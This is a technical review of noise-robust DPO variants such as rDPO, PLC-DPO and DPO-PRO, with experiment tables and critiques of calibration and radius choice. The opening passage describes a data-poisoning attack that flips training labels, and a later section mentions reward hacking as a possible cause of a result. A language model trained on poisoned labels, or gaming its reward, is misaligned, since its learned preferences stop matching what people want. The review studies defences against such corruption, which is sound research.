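Jian and Yang compared rDPO with the label-robustness part of TPO alone in an experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker reverses some of the training labels. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to continue short emotional texts. The correct labels came from a reward model that favoured fear over anger. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test pairs.

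When the preference labels were reversed on randomly chosen pairs, rDPO was the most accurate method, and TPO generally beat plain DPO and was about as good as Dr. DPO. When the labels were instead reversed on the pairs with the widest gap in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates, and TPO beat every other method at high rates.

Both results fit the formulas. The second attack flips every label on the widest-gap pairs and leaves the rest correct, so no single flip rate describes the data. rDPO pushes hardest towards the false labels, while TPO limits how confident the model becomes in any label. Jian and Yang suggest that this limit may explain TPO's advantage.

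The settings put rDPO at some disadvantage because Jian and Yang tried ε values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, which were too small to correct for a flip rate of 0.4. With a true preference of 0.9, the recorded probability would be 0.58, and correcting with ε = 0.2 would raise it only to 0.63. They also chose each method's setting using clean validation labels, which a developer with poisoned data may not have. Accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks higher, and random flips below 50% do not change the majority preference. The test therefore measures how well each method learns the ranking from noisy data, but not whether its margins are correct.

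*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, with 30% of labels flipped at random. Each entry below gives the score from a separate reward model, where zero is the starting model's average, followed by the win rate according to a GPT judge.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.66, 56.8% | 2.18, 46.3% |
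| cDPO | 3.18, 60.5% | 2.38, 46.9% |
| rDPO | 3.30, 62.1% | 2.60, 50.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 3.39, 61.6% | 2.69, 52.5% |
| PORT | 3.82, 67.6% | 2.98, 53.6% |

rDPO beats cDPO on all four measures, as the theory for random flips predicts. The gap in reward on the Llama model is small, at 0.12, while cDPO's score had a standard deviation of 0.25 over three runs. cDPO also beats plain DPO, even though smoothing moves the target margin in the wrong direction for random flips. Its finite target on each label probably helps by making the model less likely to memorise the flipped ones.

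Zhu and colleagues also simulated labels that are less reliable when two responses are close in quality, by multiplying the reward gap by a number α before drawing the label. With α = 0.5, a true preference of 0.90 becomes 0.75, almost the same as with 20% random flips. But a true preference of 0.99 becomes 0.91, whereas random flips would give 0.79. rDPO with ε = 0.2 would fit the first pair fairly well but give the second an infinite target margin. Plain DPO would halve every target margin, which a developer who knew α could correct by halving β.

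When Zhu and colleagues tested label flips that depend on the reward gap on safety data, they did not include cDPO or rDPO. Dr. DPO raised the share of safe responses from 0.38 to 0.48 when 40% of labels were flipped at a constant rate, but only to 0.44 when flips depended on the reward gap.

### Inferring which labels are wrong

A flip rate describes a whole dataset and does not identify which labels are wrong. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to find the wrong labels during training, mostly by checking whether each label matches the model's current prediction.

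*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats every recorded label as a mixture of three cases: clean, flipped or tied. It standardises the pair's margin by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation. The result, z, is high when the model agrees with the label more than usual. In the default settings, the three cases get scores of z/0.55, −z/0.55 and −|z|/1.15, plus a constant for each case. A softmax then turns these scores into positive weights, q_clean, q_flip and q_tie, that add up to one.

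A clean pair uses the ordinary DPO loss and a flipped pair uses the loss on the reversed label. The loss for a tie is log(1 + exp(|m|)), which equals ℓ₁ + max(m, 0). This is the total-variation loss with a radius of 1, so PLC-DPO contains a label-only robust loss as one of its parts. The full loss is

ℓ₁ + w·[q_flip·m + q_tie·max(m, 0)],

where w is between 0 and 0.85 and grows with the largest of the three weights. PLC-DPO therefore combines cDPO's term with the total-variation term, and replaces the fixed ε and ρ with values that it estimates for each pair.

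Cho and colleagues do not give the three constants in their published settings. The table below shows the weights, assuming the constants are equal and z and the margin have the same sign. The last column is the soft label the model effectively trains on.

| z | q_clean | q_flip | q_tie | Soft label for the recorded winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
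| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The row for z = 0 is odd because the evidence is weakest there, yet w is zero, so the pair gets the plain DPO loss, which treats the label as certain. With equal constants, the tie weight is never the largest of the three, which may be why the tie case contributes little. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the tie case lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip case lowered it to 51.6%.

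PLC-DPO uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training, because the margins at the start are uninformative about the labels. Without this delay and the limit on uncertain corrections, the win rate was 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They calculate that when labels flip at a constant rate, reducing the weight of suspicious pairs early in training removes more correct information than noise.

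### Does PLC-DPO find the wrong labels?

Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels and measured how well q_flip identified the flipped pairs. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher q_flip than a randomly chosen unaltered pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average q_flip was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. There were four times as many unaltered pairs, so they received about 62% of the total q_flip. Some of them probably had wrong labels already, since a separate reward model ranked 23% of pairs in the clean data opposite to their labels.

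Detection was much worse when they corrupted only the pairs they class as hard. With 5% of labels flipped, the same measure was 29%, so the method rated correct labels as more suspect than reversed ones. It was the leading case for 26% of all pairs. The measure rose to 49% with 20% of labels flipped and 59% with 30%.

PLC-DPO still won 60.5% of comparisons against DPO on average across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. It had almost no advantage on two relatively clean datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, where it averaged 50.6% and 50.2%. After 30% of the labels were flipped at random, its win rates on three benchmarks averaged 72.3% and 69.5% against DPO models trained on the same corrupted data.

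The choice of judge affects the size of these gains. The main judge was the same reward model that Cho and colleagues used to check q_flip. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter PLC-DPO model had a 76.9% win rate under this judge and 61.3% under Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the Vicuna win rate had a standard deviation of 7 points.

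Cho and colleagues compare DPO with a method called rDPO, but they may have tested a length-controlled method with a similar name instead of the debiasing method, because the paper they cite for it is about separating length from quality. Their rDPO had win rates of only 48.1% and 41.5% against DPO in the tests with 30% random flips, which would be strong evidence against debiasing if they tested the right method, since debiasing should handle this kind of error best. The results of Jian and Yang and of Zhu and colleagues are better evidence on debiasing.

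### Other ways to use the model's own judgment

Cho and colleagues also describe three related methods. RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be correct and weights the recorded and reversed orders accordingly. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering of suspicious pairs. γ-PO gives each pair its own margin adjustment. Unnecessary correction can make results much worse. On Nectar, ROPO's win rate against DPO was 69.3% with 30% of labels flipped, but only 25.9% on the original labels.

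PORT adjusts individual tokens instead of whole pairs. It compares the tokens at the same position in the two responses and gives a position less weight when the model finds the rejected response's token unusually likely. In the published settings, the weights range from 1.11 to 2.02, so no position gets less weight than in plain DPO. Multiplying every position's weight by about 1.5 is the same as raising β by half, which may explain part of PORT's advantage.

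All these methods have difficulty with systematic bias. If a judge model always prefers longer answers, the model in training learns to prefer them too, so its margins agree with the biased labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when the model and the reference model make the same errors.

Margins are also a weak substitute for several votes per pair. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 when the annotators agreed and 0.090 when they were split. A soft label made from the same votes would be 1 for a unanimous pair and 0.75 for a three-to-one split.

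## Where do the label probabilities and the size of the uncertainty come from?

DPO-PRO needs a soft label q for every pair and a radius ρ that limits how far the adversary can move q. Kim and colleagues list five sources for q: votes from several annotators, repeated verdicts from a judge model, a number stated in the judge's output, the probabilities the judge assigns to the two possible answers, and scores from a reward model. Each source leaves some error in q. More votes reduce random error, so ρ can be based on the number of votes, but they don't reduce systematic error.

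### Votes from people

The most direct way to estimate label probabilities is to average annotators' votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels this way from four public datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These averages have the same random error as an opinion poll. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is 0.23 with four votes and 0.05 with a hundred.

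Careless annotators add an error that averaging doesn't remove. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models annotators who consider a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise choose at random, which pulls the average towards one half. With η = 0.8, a true preference of 0.90 becomes 0.82, as if 10% of the labels had flipped at random. A developer who knows η can therefore correct the labels as they would for a known flip rate.

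The votes also need to come from different people, because asking one person repeatedly would hide much of the disagreement between people. In a study of AI-generated video, *WorldJen* (2026), one annotator judged 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them, while different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time. If every pair had the same soft label, these rates would imply labels of about 0.95 and 0.79, respectively.

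### Probabilities from a judge model

A source of soft labels is calibrated if people prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs that it labels 0.8. The calibration error is the average gap between the labels and the actual rates. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured this error for eight judge models by comparing each judge's confidence in its verdicts with its accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest error among the eight.

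| Source of the confidence | Human preference pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the judge | 0.09 to 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Share of ten repeated verdicts | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Linear probe | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

Repeated verdicts vary most in quality. On the human preference pairs, repeated verdicts had an error of 0.08 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.23 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. A judge that gives the same verdict ten times produces a label of 0 or 1, even if people often disagree with that verdict. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 verdicts per pair and found that ten worked best.

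The linear probe is a small model that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether the verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues trained it partly on human preference pairs, where it usually had the lowest error. On RewardBench, a benchmark with easier pairs, it was often the worst of the three because its predictions were too cautious. A correction fitted to one dataset can therefore make labels worse on another.

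Token probabilities, the ones a judge assigns to the two possible answers, can be much further off. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them with stated probabilities on 490 pairs:

| Range | Stated probability | Actual win rate | Token probability | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
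| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. According to the paper, this is because token probabilities reflect the judge's confidence after it has committed to an answer format. Individual rows are noisy with so few pairs, but the last row shows a serious problem for DPO-PRO. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can lower a label of 0.98 only to 0.94. It would need a radius of about 7 to reach 0.61.

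Stated probabilities are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models mostly output confidence values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. As a result, many pairs with different true preferences will have the same label.

### Scores from a reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward model's two scores into a probability, and the result depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a label of 0.7 into 0.9998.

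This matters for the UltraFeedback experiment, in which Kim and colleagues took their labels from a reward model. They report average rewards of several hundred, and a reward gap of 10 already gives a label of 0.99995. Labels that close to 1 would make DPO-PRO almost identical to DPO when no noise is added, yet their results without added noise differ between radii. Either they rescaled the scores first, which the paper does not mention, or those differences are variation between runs.

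Developers can fit the scale to data. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which replaces the score difference d with a·d + b before applying σ. It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and reports good calibration on the other half. For soft labels, b should be zero, because otherwise the preference would depend on the order of the two responses.

The most accurate reward model may not give the best-calibrated probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, and found that calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is less informative about correctness in these areas because a small error can ruin a whole answer.

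### What calibration leaves out

A calibrated judge can still mislabel particular kinds of pairs, because calibration constrains only averages. Suppose a judge gives a label of 0.7 to two equally large groups of pairs. In one group, the first response is longer and 55% of people prefer it. In the other, the first response is shorter and 85% prefer it. The average is 70%, so the judge is calibrated, but its labels overstate how often people prefer the longer response in the first group and understate how often they prefer the shorter one in the second. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues more generally that such deviations can move the learned reward away from what people want even when the judge is calibrated.

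*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judge models to predict the full distribution of human judgments instead of a single correct label. This is the right target, but comparing variances is not enough to test whether a judge has learned it. As *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, so a judge can predict the amount of disagreement perfectly and still favour the wrong response. DPO-PRO's penalty, √(ρq(1 − q)), has the same limitation because it is equal at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8.

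### What if each pair has one hard label?

If each pair has one hard label, DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO unless the developer first smooths the label to 1 − ε. Smoothing gives every pair the same penalty coefficient, √(ρε(1 − ε)), before clipping.

Smoothing first often leads back to a simpler method. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary lowers the label from 0.95 to 0.881 when the model agrees with the recorded winner. When the model disagrees, the adversary raises the label until clipping stops it at 1, which is the original hard label. The loss is therefore

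ℓ₁ + 0.119·max(m, 0),

where ℓ₁ is the DPO loss on the recorded label. This is exactly the total-variation loss that Jian and Yang use, with a radius of 0.119. The two methods coincide whenever ρ is at least ε/(1 − ε), or 0.053 in this case. The developer has to choose two numbers, but only their combined effect matters, and a single vote per pair says nothing about either.

### A radius from the number of votes

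With n independent votes, a radius of 1/n lets the adversary move a label by one standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, and the radius grows with the square of that distance, so a 95% interval corresponds to

ρ = 1.96²/n = 3.84/n.

A radius of about 0.38 is appropriate for ten votes, and a radius of 0.1 for about 38. In one version of their public-health experiment, Kim and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 with ten judge queries per pair, which corresponds to an interval of about 68%.

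With ρ = 3.84/n, the model learns which response to prefer only from pairs whose majority is statistically significant at the 5% level. For the other pairs, the adversary's interval includes 0.5, so the target margin is zero.

| Votes per pair | Radius | Soft labels with a zero target | Smallest majority that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 3–0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 5–0 |
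| 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 8–2 |
| 38 | 0.10 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 25–13 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 60–40 |

A developer could also give each pair its own radius, based on its number of votes.

A 95% interval on every pair is very cautious for the dataset as a whole. Random errors on different pairs partly cancel when one network learns from all of them, but the adversary moves every label against the model at once. Plain DPO can learn from a large dataset with one vote per pair, even though no single vote is statistically significant. This is a reason to use a radius smaller than 3.84/n when the errors are random.

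### When every vote agrees

The formula fails for unanimous votes, because the ambiguity set shrinks to a single point when q is 1, so DPO-PRO treats the label as certain. But a true share of 0.74 would still produce ten votes out of ten about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound after ten unanimous votes is only about 0.74. With three or five votes and the 95% rule, only unanimous pairs train the model to prefer one response over the other, and those pairs get no penalty.

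Some statistical intervals handle this case, including the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2019) uses it to limit the overall label probabilities that the adversary may choose. For ten unanimous votes, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1. A simpler fix is to add one imaginary vote for each response, so that 10–0 becomes 11–1, and then apply the chi-squared formula with n = 12. The table compares the resulting target margins.

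| Vote | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.38 | One vote added to each side, ρ = 0.32 | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 10–0 | infinite | 1.15 | 0.81 |

Under the original formula, one dissenting vote in ten lowers the target from infinity to 0.92. Both repairs remove this jump, and both fit DPO-PRO's loss, which works with any interval around q. Adding imaginary votes is a form of smoothing whose effect fades as real votes accumulate, whereas a fixed ε smooths a 3–0 vote and a 300–0 vote equally.

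### Why ten judge queries are not ten votes

These intervals assume that each vote is an independent measurement of what people prefer. Ten verdicts from one judge may be independent measurements of the judge's own tendencies, but they all share its biases. Suppose again that 55% of people prefer the long necklace answer, while a judge biased towards length chooses it 74% of the time. More queries bring q closer to 0.74. With ten queries and q = 0.74, the 95% rule lets the adversary choose any label from 0.47 to 1, which includes the true value of 0.55. Beyond about 20 queries the interval excludes 0.55, and with 100 it runs from 0.65 to 0.83. Extra queries therefore narrow the interval around the wrong value, and they can't reveal the bias, since an unbiased judge could give the same verdicts.

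Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. They built ten judges from five open models with two prompt styles each. The correlation on RewardBench was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. On UltraFeedback they were worth 3.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five.

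With 3.4 effective votes, the 95% rule gives a radius of about 1.1, three times the value for ten independent votes. This is only a rough guide. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number summarises lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

Stronger judges share more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Combining six frontier judges with five weaker open ones raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8.

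The evidence on how to choose a varied panel of judges is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, found that 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found a similar family effect on UltraFeedback but the opposite on RewardBench.

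A larger radius cannot help when all the judges make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The task had more than two possible answers, but in a preference comparison, nine wrong verdicts would be a unanimous vote for the worse response, and DPO-PRO would apply no penalty. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes.

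### How do developers choose the radius in practice?

Most papers try several radii. Kim and colleagues report results for each radius they tested and give no rule for choosing one in advance. Wu, Qian and colleagues say that the radius of their ranking method must be tuned, and leave choosing it adaptively to future work. They also trained models on fresh responses ranked by a reward model, with four responses per prompt. A radius of 0.02 gave the largest reward gain on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. On the eight-billion-parameter model, 0.05 was best and 0.02 did worse than no robustness. Some of this difference may be variation between runs, but the results don't support using one radius everywhere.

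PLC-DPO's tie weight comes close to an adaptive radius, but it ignores how many votes the pair received.

Choosing the radius by performance on held-out data can also make the ambiguity set too small to contain the distribution it is meant to guard against. Frogner and colleagues found this in logistic regression with a Wasserstein distance. On a breast-cancer dataset with 20 labelled examples, the radius with the best held-out performance was about 1% of the distance to the test distribution. It still improved predictions, but by acting as ordinary regularisation. For their own method, which uses unlabelled data to restrict the adversary, they suggest the largest radius that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen threshold.

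*RewardUQ* (2026) checks uncertainty intervals more directly, using a measure that penalises a lower bound above the true preference probability or an upper bound below it. A developer could apply this to DPO-PRO by grouping pairs with similar labels and checking whether each group's actual preference rate falls within the adversary's interval.

Either approach needs held-out labels from a better source than the training labels. If the same biased judge labels both sets, a model that copies the bias will score well on the held-out data, and the search will tend to pick a small radius.

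## How well did the first label-only method do in experiments?

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback and on a public-health task in which a language model writes rules that decide which mothers receive phone calls. DPO-PRO usually beat plain DPO and Dr. DPO when the labels were very noisy. These wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because in several of those tests the DPO-PRO loss is lowest for a model that has learned almost nothing from the labels. Skipping preference training might have worked just as well, but Kim and colleagues didn't report the model's score before that training.

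The experiments appear in a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, listed as *DPO-PRO*, and in a paper that Kim and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. In both abstracts, they write that the method "consistently improves robustness to noisy preference signals". However, the workshop paper and a preprint of the conference paper report very different numbers on UltraFeedback.

### Simulating noisy labels

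The true preference for each UltraFeedback pair, q*, came from Eurus 7B, a reward model trained for that dataset. Kim and colleagues turned its scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, then mixed each probability with its opposite:

q = (1 − α)·q* + α·(1 − q*).

A true preference of 0.9 becomes a training label of 0.82 when α is 0.1, 0.66 when α is 0.3, and 0.42 when α is 0.6. At α = 0.5, every label is 0.5 and carries no information. Above 0.5, the labels favor the less preferred response, so training with α = 0.6 is the same as reversing every label and training with α = 0.4.

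The workshop paper uses α = 0.3 as low noise and α = 0.6 as high noise. Both are well above the 5% to 20% flip rates that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), cover most real annotation noise.

DPO-PRO received the exact mixed probability for each pair, but not α. Plain DPO used hard labels, presumably each drawn from the pair's mixed probability. DPO-PRO therefore had more information about every pair, which could help it even without an adversary.

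The experiments used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. It went through two passes of supervised training and then one pass of preference training. The workshop paper reports three measures of its answers to the evaluation prompts. The first is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored Phi-3-mini's answer above the dataset's preferred answer. The second is the average reward, and the third is a win rate with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Because the reward model also defined the true labels, the first two measures show how well training recovered the reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

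### The workshop results

Each entry below gives the reward-model win rate, the average reward and the GPT-4o-mini win rate, in that order.

| Training | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6%, 924, 43.2% | 27.8%, 713, 35.2% | 22.0%, 447, 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3%, 913, 41.7% | 27.7%, 695, 33.3% | 23.2%, 500, 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2%, 781, 40.3% | 27.0%, 656, 33.5% | 24.1%, 499, 28.0% |
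| Plain DPO | 29.8%, 877, 43.8% | 28.2%, 729, 36.2% | 21.8%, 400, 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4%, 898, 44.9% | 29.1%, 754, 38.8% | 21.4%, 419, 25.5% |

At every radius, DPO-PRO beat both baselines on all three measures at α = 0.6 but lost to both on all three at α = 0.3. The workshop paper's summary claim that DPO-PRO leads on the reward-model measures at all noise levels is therefore wrong for α = 0.3. Without noise, DPO-PRO led on those measures at the two smaller radii and trailed at the largest, and GPT-4o-mini's judgments slightly favoured the baselines.

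Dr. DPO's lead at α = 0.3 would fit its published loss, if that is the version the experiment used.

The workshop table has no error bars, but if the evaluation used 2,000 prompts, as in the preprint, each win rate has a standard error of about one point. At α = 0.6, the lead of DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 over DPO would then be 1.7 standard errors on the reward-model win rate. At α = 0.3, Dr. DPO's lead over the best DPO-PRO model would be 2.4 standard errors, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The evidence that DPO-PRO loses at moderate noise is therefore about as strong as the evidence that it wins at extreme noise.

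These standard errors cover only the choice of evaluation prompts. Training the same model again with a different random seed would also change the scores, and neither paper reports repeated runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this variation by comparing DPO variants on school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds per method. Plain DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and two noise-robust variants beat it by about one point each, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The variation on UltraFeedback could be smaller or larger, but most of the gaps in the workshop table are of a similar size.

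### Why DPO-PRO wins when the labels are reversed

The target margins explain much of the pattern. The next table shows them for a pair with a true preference of 0.9, whose correct target margin is 2.20.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Target without robustness | 2.20 | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| Target with ρ = 0.008 | 1.93 | 0.48 | −0.14 |
| Target with ρ = 0.03 | 1.72 | 0.31 | 0 |
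| Target with ρ = 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.04 | 0 |

At α = 0.3, the noise has already moved the target towards zero, and DPO-PRO's penalty moves it further from the truth. Consistent with this, the average reward falls from 729 for plain DPO to 713, 695 and 656 as the radius grows. At α = 0.6, the noise has moved the target to the wrong side of zero, and the penalty moves it back towards zero. The win rate under the reward model rises with the radius, from 21.8% for plain DPO to 24.1%.

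At α = 0.6, every label in the dataset lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with a radius of 0.1 every pair has a target margin of zero. The reference model then minimises the loss. DPO-PRO's lead at α = 0.6 therefore mostly shows that keeping the reference model unchanged is better than training it on reversed labels.

Comparing DPO-PRO with the reference model would show whether it did anything more. Neither the workshop paper nor the preprint reports the reference model's score, but it can be roughly estimated from the other results. At α = 0.5, the labels are uninformative, so plain DPO should end up close to the reference model, apart from any damage caused by memorising random labels. Linear interpolation between plain DPO's results at α = 0.3 and α = 0.6 gives a win rate of 23.9% and an average reward of 510 at α = 0.5. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 scored almost the same at α = 0.6, with 24.1%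 and 499. The match is looser for GPT-4o-mini, where the estimate is 30.0% and DPO-PRO scored 28.0%.

### Was the true preference in the ambiguity set?

DPO-PRO's guarantee is relevant here only if its ambiguity set contains the true preference q*, which requires a radius at least as large as the chi-squared distance of q* from the training label q. For a true preference of 0.9, this distance is 0.26 at α = 0.3 and 0.95 at α = 0.6. The largest radius in the workshop experiment was 0.1, so the true preference was outside the set in both cases. With that radius, the set contains the true preference only for the pairs with the weakest preferences, those with q* between 0.24 and 0.76 at α = 0.3 and between 0.37 and 0.63 at α = 0.6.

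A larger radius would not have solved the problem. At a radius of 0.26, every label from 0.27 to 0.73 has a target margin of zero, and at α = 0.3 all labels lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A set large enough to contain a true preference of 0.9 would therefore leave the model with nothing to learn from any pair. If the developer knew the flip rate, correcting the labels would work better.

The α = 0.1 condition, which has the least added noise in the preprint, suits DPO-PRO much better and brings the experiment closest to the theory. The noise changes a true preference of 0.9 to 0.82, and a set with a radius of 0.04 is large enough to contain the true value. With a radius of 0.1, the set contains nearly every possible true preference, and this pair still has a target margin of 0.84.

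### A second set of results with the opposite trend

In the preprint, Kim and colleagues used α values of 0.1 and 0.3 and added rDPO as a baseline. They also ran DPO-PRO with a radius of zero, which is the same as soft-label DPO. The table gives the reward-model win rate and the average reward for Phi-3-mini.

| Training | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 10.8%, −372 | 14.7%, −5 | 21.1%, 419 |
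| Plain DPO | 14.2%, −21 | 17.9%, 256 | 21.5%, 426 |
| Dr. DPO | 14.0%, −53 | 17.1%, 165 | 21.0%, 435 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0 | 15.3%, 106 | 18.6%, 274 | 21.1%, 446 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 17.7%, 218 | 19.9%, 346 | 22.7%, 496 |

DPO-PRO leads in every column. The standard errors are just under one point for the win rates and 30 to 37 for the rewards. The zero-radius row separates the effect of soft labels from that of the adversary. Without added noise, DPO-PRO leads plain DPO by 3.5 points, of which soft labels account for 1.1 and the adversary for 2.4. At α = 0.3, soft labels did not raise the win rate, and the adversary added 1.6 points.

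But every method in this table improved as the labels got worse, whereas every method in the workshop paper declined. Plain DPO on clean labels had a win rate of 14.2% in the preprint and 29.8% in the workshop paper. That gap is more than four times DPO-PRO's largest lead over plain DPO in either table. The two texts list the same model and training settings for this dataset, and neither explains the gap.

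Kim and colleagues call the improvement surprising and suggest reward hacking as the cause. On this account, DPO on a fixed dataset picks up accidental patterns, and noise limits the damage by weakening what the model learns. This fits the results on clean labels, where rDPO, which pushes margins up hardest, scored worst and DPO-PRO, which pushes least, scored best. But training on reversed labels would produce the same pattern. Measuring how often each model ranks held-out pairs correctly would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that exploits accidental patterns can still rank most pairs correctly, while one trained on reversed labels would rank most of them wrongly.

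Either way, less learning gave better scores in these runs, and DPO-PRO may have led because it learned least. At α = 0.3 and a radius of 0.1, any pair with a true preference between 0.12 and 0.88 has a zero target. DPO-PRO's average reward with these settings was 496, close to the 499 it got in the workshop paper at α = 0.6, where every pair has a zero target. Both numbers may be the reference model's reward. If so, preference training on clean labels raised the reward to about 900 in one set of runs but lowered plain DPO's reward below zero in the other.

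The preprint includes two more tests on UltraFeedback. In one, Kim and colleagues moved each label towards the opposite answer by a random amount between zero and α. This test gave DPO-PRO its largest leads over plain DPO, 21.5% to 17.1% at α = 0.1 and 22.8% to 17.7% at α = 0.3. Again, DPO-PRO scored higher with added noise than on clean labels, where it scored 17.7%. The other test repeated the original noise with Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. DPO-PRO led on clean labels and at α = 0.3, where it won 28.9% against 26.1% for the best baseline. At α = 0.1, the condition where its guarantee fits best, Dr. DPO led by 24.6% to 23.7%, a difference well within the error.

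None of the noise in the UltraFeedback experiments depended on the content of the responses, and noise that does can reverse a ranking of methods. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares plain DPO and Dr. DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues with two kinds of flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO ordered 62.7% of test pairs correctly and DPO 58.5%. When the flips depended on response length, Dr. DPO fell to 48.3%, below DPO's 54.3%. Neither paper reports a comparable test of DPO-PRO. Jian and Yang's October 2026 overview of robust DPO methods includes rDPO and Dr. DPO but not DPO-PRO.

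### Deciding which mothers to call

The public-health task uses data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends automated health messages by phone to mothers in India. Its health workers can also make a limited number of live calls to keep mothers engaged with the programme. Kim and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers, with 210 live calls a week. Each mother is either engaged or not, and the simulation uses past data to set her chances of switching between the two, with and without a call.

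This is a restless bandit problem, in which someone must choose a few of many changing processes to act on while the others keep changing. Finding the best plan is generally intractable, so the simulation uses a standard shortcut, the Whittle index. For each mother, the index is the extra reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. The 210 mothers with the highest indices get the calls.

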